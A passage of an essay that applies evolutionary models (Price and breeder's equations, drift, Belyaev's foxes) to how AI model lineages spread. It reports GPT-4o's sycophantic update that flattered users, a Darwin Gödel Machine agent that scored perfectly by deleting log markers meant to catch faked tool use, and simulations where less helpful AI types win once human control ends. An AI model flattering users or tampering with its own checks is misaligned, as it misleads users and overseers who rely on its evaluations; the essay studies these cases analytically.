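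A fine-tune avoids this problem because its weights came from its parent, however differently it behaves. The problem remains when a company studies a rival's chatbot and then trains its own model from scratch. The equation is therefore most useful for open models with recorded parents, and less useful for leading hosted models, which mostly influence one another indirectly.

The result also depends on which trait is chosen. If the trait is membership in the Qwen family, every fine-tune of a Qwen model has it, so transmission change is zero and selection accounts for the family's whole rise. That doesn't show that any particular behaviour of Qwen models caused the rise.

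### Confounders

Even an accurate selection term is only a covariance, so it doesn't show that the trait affected the number of offspring. Model C may have had six offspring because it agreed with people, or only because it was free. Anything that affects the number of offspring and also happens to correlate with the trait is a confounder.

Model size is an obvious confounder. Suppose small models average 50 derivatives and large ones average 5, and a friendly manner has no effect on the number. If 80 of 100 friendly models are small, compared with 20 of 100 blunt ones, the friendly models will average 41 derivatives and the blunt ones 14. The difference disappears when friendly and blunt models of the same size are compared.

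Lambert and Brand partly credit Llama 3's success in 2024 to its permissive licence and range of sizes. Whether these are confounders depends on the question. A licence can pass from parent to child and affect how far a model spreads, so it is part of why one family is fitter than another. But it is a confounder if a researcher wants to know whether the model's behaviour caused the difference in fitness.

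| Confounder | How it can mislead | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Price | People use a cheap model in spite of its behaviour | Usage before and after a price change |
| Licence | Developers build on the model they are legally free to use | Comparing models under the same licence |
| Model size | Small models run on more people's hardware | Comparing models in the same size class |
| Default placement | People use whatever the app opens with | Counting only people who could choose |
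| Developer's brand | People try a famous company's model first | Blind comparisons, or two models from one developer |

Qwen 3 and Llama 4 both came out in April 2025, but they differ too much in size for a fair comparison. Qwen 3 included models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, while the smallest Llama 4 model had 109 billion. Two models that Alibaba made from the same 235-billion-parameter vision model are a closer match. One answers directly and the other reasons at length first. By May 2026, the direct version had 4.0 million downloads and the reasoning version had 3.5 million. Brand, size and licence can't explain that difference, although automated downloads might.

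Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, also removes the effect of brand. Chinese open models lead American ones by much less on Arena than in downloads. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to pick the best model available. That is plausible, but differences in model size and licence could also have widened the gap.

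**Price changes.** When a developer cuts the price of a model without changing its weights, the model's behaviour can't explain a sudden rise in use. If a model gains on a rival at 0.05 a month before a price cut and 0.20 a month after, the cut probably accounts for the extra 0.15, unless something else happened at the same time. A third model whose price stayed the same can help check for that. If it also began gaining on the rival in the month of the cut, the rival may have got worse.

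**Withdrawals.** When a company withdraws a model, its users have to switch to another, and their choices are evidence of what they valued. If most of them switched to the rival with the most similar tone, even though it cost more and scored lower, tone probably mattered. If most switched to the app's default, convenience may have mattered more. The researcher would also need to know which models other users switched to that month, since a popular new model might have attracted everyone.

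Companies can improve on all of these methods by running A/B tests, in which they give a new version of a model to a randomly chosen group of users and compare that group with everyone else. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the version they use. However, the company learns only about the effects it measures during the test.

### The GPT-4o case

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, made it the default model in ChatGPT, and released a series of versions under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year.

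On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In Price's terms this was transmission change, because training made the new version differ from its parent.

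OpenAI then applied a form of selection when it decided whether to release the new version. The update looked good in standard tests, and the A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that a company which releases only updates that improve user retention is in effect training its models to retain users, even if nobody intends this. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things. The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation reports that OpenAI optimized ChatGPT to increase interaction.

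But OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release, because of the same trait that had helped it pass the A/B test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update must have had a very large number of running copies for a few days and then none.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Lai argues that individual complaints became a collective protest because users were denied a choice.

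The protest had at least three possible causes: the model's warmth, the effort of changing working habits, and anger at losing the choice. The last two could have produced a protest even if the model had been much colder. We can't tell from Lai's data how common each motive was among all users, because the posts came from only 381 accounts and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag. OpenAI (2026) also gave a mixed explanation, writing that some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

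The newer models may not even have been less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, argues against that explanation. It is also hard to test, because the latest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024 (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026) and may lack whatever users liked about later versions.

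OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite what Fortune called another revolt by users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But only paying subscribers could use the model selector (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026), so most users couldn't have chosen it. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small share.

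### What GPT-4o shows about survival

The case is good evidence that a protest can extend a model's life. OpenAI reversed its decision within days and cited users' feedback. The return gave GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT, after its first 15. Few copies probably ran in those extra months compared with when the model was the default, so the effect on its fitness depends on whether a researcher counts months of survival or copies in use.

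The evidence that warmth caused the protest is weaker. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, but wrote that only GPT-4o deserved "special context", which suggests that people cared less about the others. But GPT-4o had been the default, so many more people had the chance to become attached to it. A warm model that few people had used might have disappeared without a protest.

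GPT-4o's warmth may have outlasted the model. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to their personality. If those models were warmer than GPT-5, that was transmission change, because OpenAI altered the successors in response to complaints. Counting only models descended from GPT-4o's weights might miss this influence completely. OpenAI also pushed in the other direction, listing less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Warmth didn't guarantee a long deployment either, since OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026.

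A researcher can't tell from one model whether warmth usually helps models survive, especially if that model became famous because users saved it. The researcher would need a list of withdrawn models that included those whose withdrawal nobody protested. Suppose the list had 40 models, 20 of them warm, and developers had brought back six of the warm models and one of the others. If warmth made no difference, at least six of the seven restored models would be warm only about 5% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence that warmth helps, provided that the warm models hadn't also been the defaults and that someone had measured their warmth before they were withdrawn.

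## Whether selection is strong enough to matter over few generations

Suppose a researcher with such a list found that warm models leave 1% more offspring per generation than cold ones. If one model in a hundred is warm today, warm models would need about 460 generations to make up half of the total. At four months a generation, that would take about 153 years, so a real difference in fitness can still be too small to change much over a few generations.

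### How long a type takes to spread

The figure of 460 comes from turning the formula for the selection coefficient around. A type's log odds rise by s each generation, so the number of generations it needs to go from share p₁ to share p₂ is

t = [ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))] / s

Going from 1% to 50% raises the log odds from −4.6 to 0, which takes 4.6 / s generations:

| s per generation | Extra offspring per generation | Generations from 1% to 50% | At one month each | At four months each |
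|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 460 | 38 years | 153 years |
| 0.1 | 11% | 46 | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 0.46 | 58% | 10 | 10 months | 3.3 years |

Rare types take longer to become common. A type that starts at one in 10,000 needs about as many generations to reach 1% as it then needs to reach 50%, so for about half of that time hardly anyone would notice it. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* recommends measuring the spread of a malaria mutation over 10 to 15 generations, once it is fairly common, and extrapolating to the rest of its spread. That works only if the strength of selection doesn't depend on how common the type is. For AI it often will, because a popular model attracts tutorials and compatible software that make it even more attractive.

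The formula also gives the advantage a type would have needed to spread within a known period. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, enough for 4 to 16 cycles of training and deployment. To grow from a 1% share to 50% in 16 cycles, a type would need 33% more offspring than its rivals in every cycle. In four cycles, it would need more than three times as many. Small advantages have therefore not had time to change the mix of leading models much.

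### When luck outweighs selection

A small advantage can also get lost among chance events. If the effective population size is Nₑ, selection has a reliable influence only if, roughly,

s > 1 / Nₑ

*Molecular Population Genetics* treats s = 1/Nₑ as the borderline between drift and selection, but the change is gradual. If two types start with equal shares, the standard formula says the fitter one eventually takes over with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Nₑs)). This is 52% if s is a tenth of the threshold, 73% if s is at the threshold and over 99% if s is five times the threshold.

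| Population | Effective size | Threshold for s |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face models, estimated from downloads | At most 813 | 0.0012 or more |
| Hugging Face models, estimated from fine-tunes that share a parent | 152 | 0.007 |
| Five equally successful developers | 5 | 0.2 |
| Model families, by share of new derivatives | About 2 | 0.5 |

A 1% advantage is enough to matter eventually among Hugging Face models, but among five developers it would barely improve the odds over chance.

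Even these thresholds may be too low. *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* shows that when the numbers of two types fluctuate separately, for reasons unrelated to their fitness, selection may have to be much stronger than 1 / Nₑ to have an effect. Model families often fluctuate this way, since an outage, a price cut or a deal to put a model in a popular app can change the use of a whole family overnight.

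A rise in a type's share doesn't prove that selection favoured it. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* points out that neutral and even harmful mutations sometimes become more common, and that researchers who look at many mutations are likely to find some that did. If 100 model families started with 1% each and differed only in luck, one of them would eventually take over. Someone who studied only that family might try to explain its rise by its behaviour.

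Ordinary drift is slow, though. With an effective size of 152, it typically moves a 1% share by about 0.8 percentage points in a generation. Qwen's log odds grew by 0.22 a month for two years, which is far too fast for ordinary drift. A few large events that affected all Qwen models at once could have produced growth that fast.

### The breeder's equation

Spread times describe one type replacing another. Many traits vary by degree instead, such as how much a model flatters its users, and for these biologists use the breeder's equation:

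R = h² × S

S is the difference between the average parent and the average member of the population, counting each parent once per offspring. R is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' difference that their offspring keep. If parents are 10 points above the population's average and their offspring are 5 points above it, h² is 0.5.

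Suppose a breeder keeps the top 10% of a population whose scores follow a bell curve. Those parents average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.5, their offspring average 0.5 × 1.75, or about 0.9 standard deviations above the original mean. If selection continued to work this well, the average score after three generations would be higher than about 99.6% of scores in the original population.

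S is the same quantity as the selection term in the Price equation, but the breeder's equation assumes that only selection moves the average, which is risky for AI. In the example of the three models that agreed with users' false claims, the parents averaged 40%, selection added 10 points, and offspring kept half of any difference between their parents. The breeder's equation predicts a rise to 45%, but the offspring averaged 35% because developers had also made them all 10 points less agreeable.

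### Tame foxes

In 1959, the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known experiment on fast change under selection, using 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how the team tested each pup monthly by offering it food while trying to stroke it. They bred only the tamest foxes and trained none, so that any change would come from selection.

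By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs, and the team had to add a new top category for them, the "domesticated elite". According to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, 2% of the foxes were elite at that point. Trut gives 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, reports that by the fifteenth generation the foxes' stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes.

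In the years before Trut wrote, the team bred from only 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females. On a bell curve, that puts the average parent about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the same as keeping the top 10% overall. The team also found that about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reaction to people was genetic. The breeder's equation then gives a change of 0.35 × 1.75 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

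The foxes changed more slowly than the equation predicts. If tameness follows a bell curve, the rise in the elite share from 2% to 18% means that average tameness increased by 1.1 standard deviations in four generations, while the equation predicts about 2.5. The rise from 18% to 35% means a further increase of 0.5 in ten generations, while the equation predicts 6. The team may have selected less strictly at first. They also occasionally brought in ordinary farm foxes to limit inbreeding, which would have slowed the change. The equation can therefore greatly overestimate change beyond the next generation or two, even in a controlled experiment with a single goal.

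*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the founding foxes to Canadian farms where people had bred foxes since the 1880s, and where visitors found the animals unusually friendly. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev was selecting among genetic differences his foxes already had, which explains why they became tame so quickly. His group also tried to domesticate wild river otters, but gave up because few of them would breed in captivity. Lord and colleagues add that the fox population was small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences between the tame foxes and the others, so some of the tame foxes' other features, such as their spotted coats, may have nothing to do with tameness.

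### Where sorting stops

Selection among a fixed set of variants can't produce anything better than the best of them. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how good the best is likely to be. In n random draws from a bell curve, the highest is on average about

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

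standard deviations above the mean. For 100 draws that is 2.5.

Suppose 100 models are equally common, developers copy them exactly, and only the top 10% of copies get copied again. After one round, the ten best models remain, and the average is about 1.7 standard deviations above where it started. After two rounds, only the best model remains, 2.5 standard deviations above the starting average, and further selection can't raise the average. The breeder's equation, with a heritability of 1 because the copies are exact, predicts a gain of 3.5 standard deviations after two rounds and nearly 9 after five.

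Starting with more variants helps little. The best of 10,000 is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9. The best model in a repository the size of Hugging Face is therefore only about twice as far above average as the best of a random hundred.

Selection can change sexually reproducing animals further because each generation shuffles genes into new combinations. A fox could inherit calming genes from four grandparents, none of which was especially tame. Merging models might combine traits in a similar way, but ordinary fine-tuning starts from a single parent model.

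Reshuffling existing variation eventually stops producing change as well. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that fruit flies bred for resistance or sensitivity to alcohol diverged for 25 generations and then almost stopped responding. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes much longer responses in maize, which was still responding after more than 140 generations of selection on its seeds, and in flour beetles, whose pupae grew steadily heavier for 130 generations. In the beetles, new mutations best explain why the variation didn't run out.

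Selection can be effective even with few parents. The Longshanks mice were bred for longer shin bones from 14 to 16 pairs per generation, and *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* found a steady response through generation 17. The effective population size was 46, so an advantage needed to exceed only about 2% to outweigh drift. The researchers expected the response to last about 90 generations, roughly twice the effective population size.

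### When rival lineages are nearly equal

Lo and Zhao's November 2026 paper on coevolution includes a lower limit on how long a favoured AI lineage takes to overtake a rival. If the favoured lineage starts with z₀ instances for every one of the rival's, then

expected cycles to overtake ≥ ln(1 / z₀) / difference in growth rates

This is the same as the spread-time formula, because the difference in growth rates is the selection coefficient. It gives a minimum time because growth in their model is uneven. A shared failure can abruptly change the ratio of the two lineages, so the favoured one may go from behind to well ahead in a single cycle, and the average time to overtake includes the time needed to gain that extra lead.

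In their simulation described earlier, the half-and-half lineage, in which half of the instances help people, grows by a long-run factor of 1.78 per cycle, and the fully helpful lineage grows by 1.75. The difference in their logarithmic growth rates is 0.017 per cycle. If the half-and-half lineage started with 1% of the instances, it would need at least 275 cycles on average to match the size of the fully helpful one. That is about 70 years with three-month cycles and 275 years with yearly ones.

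Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens when people stop controlling which AI systems reproduce. They started with 101 equally common types, which helped people from 0% to 100% of the time. For 40 cycles, people cut the offspring of unhelpful instances by 30% and rewarded helpful ones. Then the penalty and the reward ended, and selection began to favour less helpful types. In the three cases they tried, the favoured types helped people 20%, 38% and 48% of the time.

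The population took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles, depending on the case, to come within five percentage points of the favoured type. Even with three-month cycles, that would take 150 to 550 years. After 50 cycles, about one human generation, the average instance still helped at least 87% of the time.

Adjustment is so slow because types close to the best one are almost as fit. With the settings of the half-and-half example, a lineage that helps people 55% of the time grows only 0.025% more slowly per cycle than one that helps 50% of the time. By the drift test, selection could reliably favor the 50% lineage only in a population with an effective size above 4,000. Lo and Zhao's model leaves out this kind of drift by treating each lineage as very large.

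When the differences are large, the same model produces very fast change. For example, the first shared failure wipes out a completely selfish lineage. The simulations are therefore better evidence that selection is slow between nearly equal lineages than that AI systems will stay helpful for centuries.

### Learning and search

A lineage can improve by means other than selection. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare selection alone with two faster processes. In the first, which they call Lamarckian, individuals learn during their lives and their offspring inherit what they learned. In the second, agents also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

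In their model, each generation faces one of two conditions, and an individual has offspring only if it chose the action that suits that condition. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if its members choose each action as often as that action succeeds. At the start, the better action for one condition succeeds 40% of the time. Then the environment changes and it succeeds 60% of the time, but only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses it that often. Lo and Zhao measure how many generations the population needs to recover the growth it loses by choosing badly:

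| Process | 90% of the loss recovered | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 125 generations | 145 | 160 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| The same, plus search with one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| The same, plus search with ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

With selection alone, most of the time is spent waiting for the rare lineage with the right behaviour to become common. If no individual had that behaviour to begin with, selection would never produce it. Learning avoids the wait because the other individuals can improve too.

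In the table, learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation. Inherited learning beats selection in the long run only if this share exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the initial growth advantage of the lineage that already has the right behaviour. Here Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8%, and the 10% in the table is only slightly above it.

Below the threshold, learning can slow the last stage of adaptation, because it makes the lineages more alike and so removes the differences that selection acts on. If learning closed only 5% of the gap per generation, the remaining loss would eventually shrink by 10% a generation, compared with 15% under selection alone. But even these slow learners would recover 99% of the loss in about 45 generations, compared with 145 under selection alone. The threshold matters mainly when the fit type is already common or the goal is near-perfect adaptation.

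A stronger assumption is that learning and search always move behaviour in the right direction. If an evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, more search only makes the agents adopt it sooner. Suppose the evaluator's target in this example were 55% instead of 60%. The agents would be close to 55% within several generations, and selection would have to correct the remaining error. Since a lineage at 60% grows only 0.5% faster than one at 55%, it would need about 1,800 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

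Lo and Zhao describe a similar case in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the evaluation looked for special markers in an agent's logs to detect when it had only pretended to use a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

### How strong selection on AI is likely to be

The argument for weak selection is strongest for the leading hosted models. Only a handful of developers make them, so chance can easily outweigh an advantage of less than about 20% per generation. These models have also been through few cycles, and their competitors change so often that a trait that helps in one cycle may hurt in the next.

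Redesign weakens selection further. Suppose models with a trait leave 20% more successors than models without it, but a fifth of those successors lose the trait when engineers change the training data or architecture. A model with the trait then leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 successors that still have it for every successor left by a model without it. The trait becomes rarer even though selection favours it. Harris's result that average fitness need not rise is a more general version of this problem.

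Open models are a better candidate for strong selection because their adoption is so unequal. In spring 2026, 200 of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face received half of the downloads. If a single trait determined popularity, those 200 models would average about 4 standard deviations above the mean. If models also became parents in proportion to their downloads, the average parent would be about 2 standard deviations above the mean, which is stronger selection than the fox breeders applied.

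No single trait determines popularity. For a trait that has a correlation of 0.3 with whatever does, the selection differential falls to 0.6 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.5, the population mean would then move by 0.3 standard deviations per generation, which is still fast. For a trait unrelated to popularity, the selection differential is zero. Winner-take-most adoption therefore speeds up selection on the traits people notice, while other traits change only by chance.

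Most lineages on Hugging Face go through one round of selection, when a developer chooses which base model to use, and then end. The average fine-tune is only about 1.3 generations from the top of its family tree. Some trees have added about a generation a month, and at that rate a type with 11% more offspring could go from 1% to 50% of the population in under four years. But most lineages end long before that, so the speed of fine-tuning matters less than it might seem.

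The case that selection can matter over few generations is strongest for automated breeding. A breeding program can run many generations in weeks, keep its criterion constant and discard every agent that fails. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its best SWE-bench score in about two weeks. Because its agents propose their own improvements, it resembles Lo and Zhao's search process more than selection among random variants. However, these programs breed small populations for a developer's test, and they may well stay a minor part of how AI systems multiply.

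Selection among AI models is probably strong enough to determine within a few years which open model families dominate, but probably too weak to shape the details of leading models' behaviour in that time, unless those details have a large effect on adoption.

### Sorting existing models and building new adaptations

Sorting determines which family dominates by changing how common existing types are. Selection can also help build new adaptations, but this takes many rounds because a useful change has to arise and spread, and then another has to arise in a lineage that has the first.

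Suppose a behaviour requires five separate changes, and each arises by chance in one model in 1,000. All five would arise together in one model in a million billion. If selection first spreads one change to half of all models, the next is quite likely to arise in a model that already has it. Spreading each change from 0.1% to 50% of models takes 6.9 / s generations, where s is the selection coefficient. With s = 0.46, that is 15 generations per change and 75 for all five, or 25 years at four months a generation. An engineer who understood the behaviour could make all five changes in the next release.

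*Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* describes the same difference in breeding experiments. The early response to selection has to come from existing variation, while a completely uniform population responds only once new mutations have built up. Both sources can contribute to the same response. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* found that one existing mutation had a large effect in highly inbred maize selected for flowering time, and that new mutations probably kept the change going.

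The recorded changes in AI models' shares are evidence of sorting. Between January 2024 and February 2026, developers increasingly chose Qwen models over Llama models as starting points. Alibaba's engineers made the improvements between Qwen versions, and they could study what had succeeded and design the next release accordingly. This process is closer to inherited learning than to the accumulation of lucky changes. Selection may still have influenced what the engineers kept, but we can't tell how much from a family's share of derivatives.

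To find cumulative adaptation, a researcher would have to follow a trait down a single line of descent. They would need to show that a change appeared in one model, that this model left more offspring than its siblings, and that a further change then appeared among those offspring and also spread. The 40-generation trees on Hugging Face are the obvious place to look, excluding those where a single developer uploaded every version. The Darwin Gödel Machine already records most of this information.
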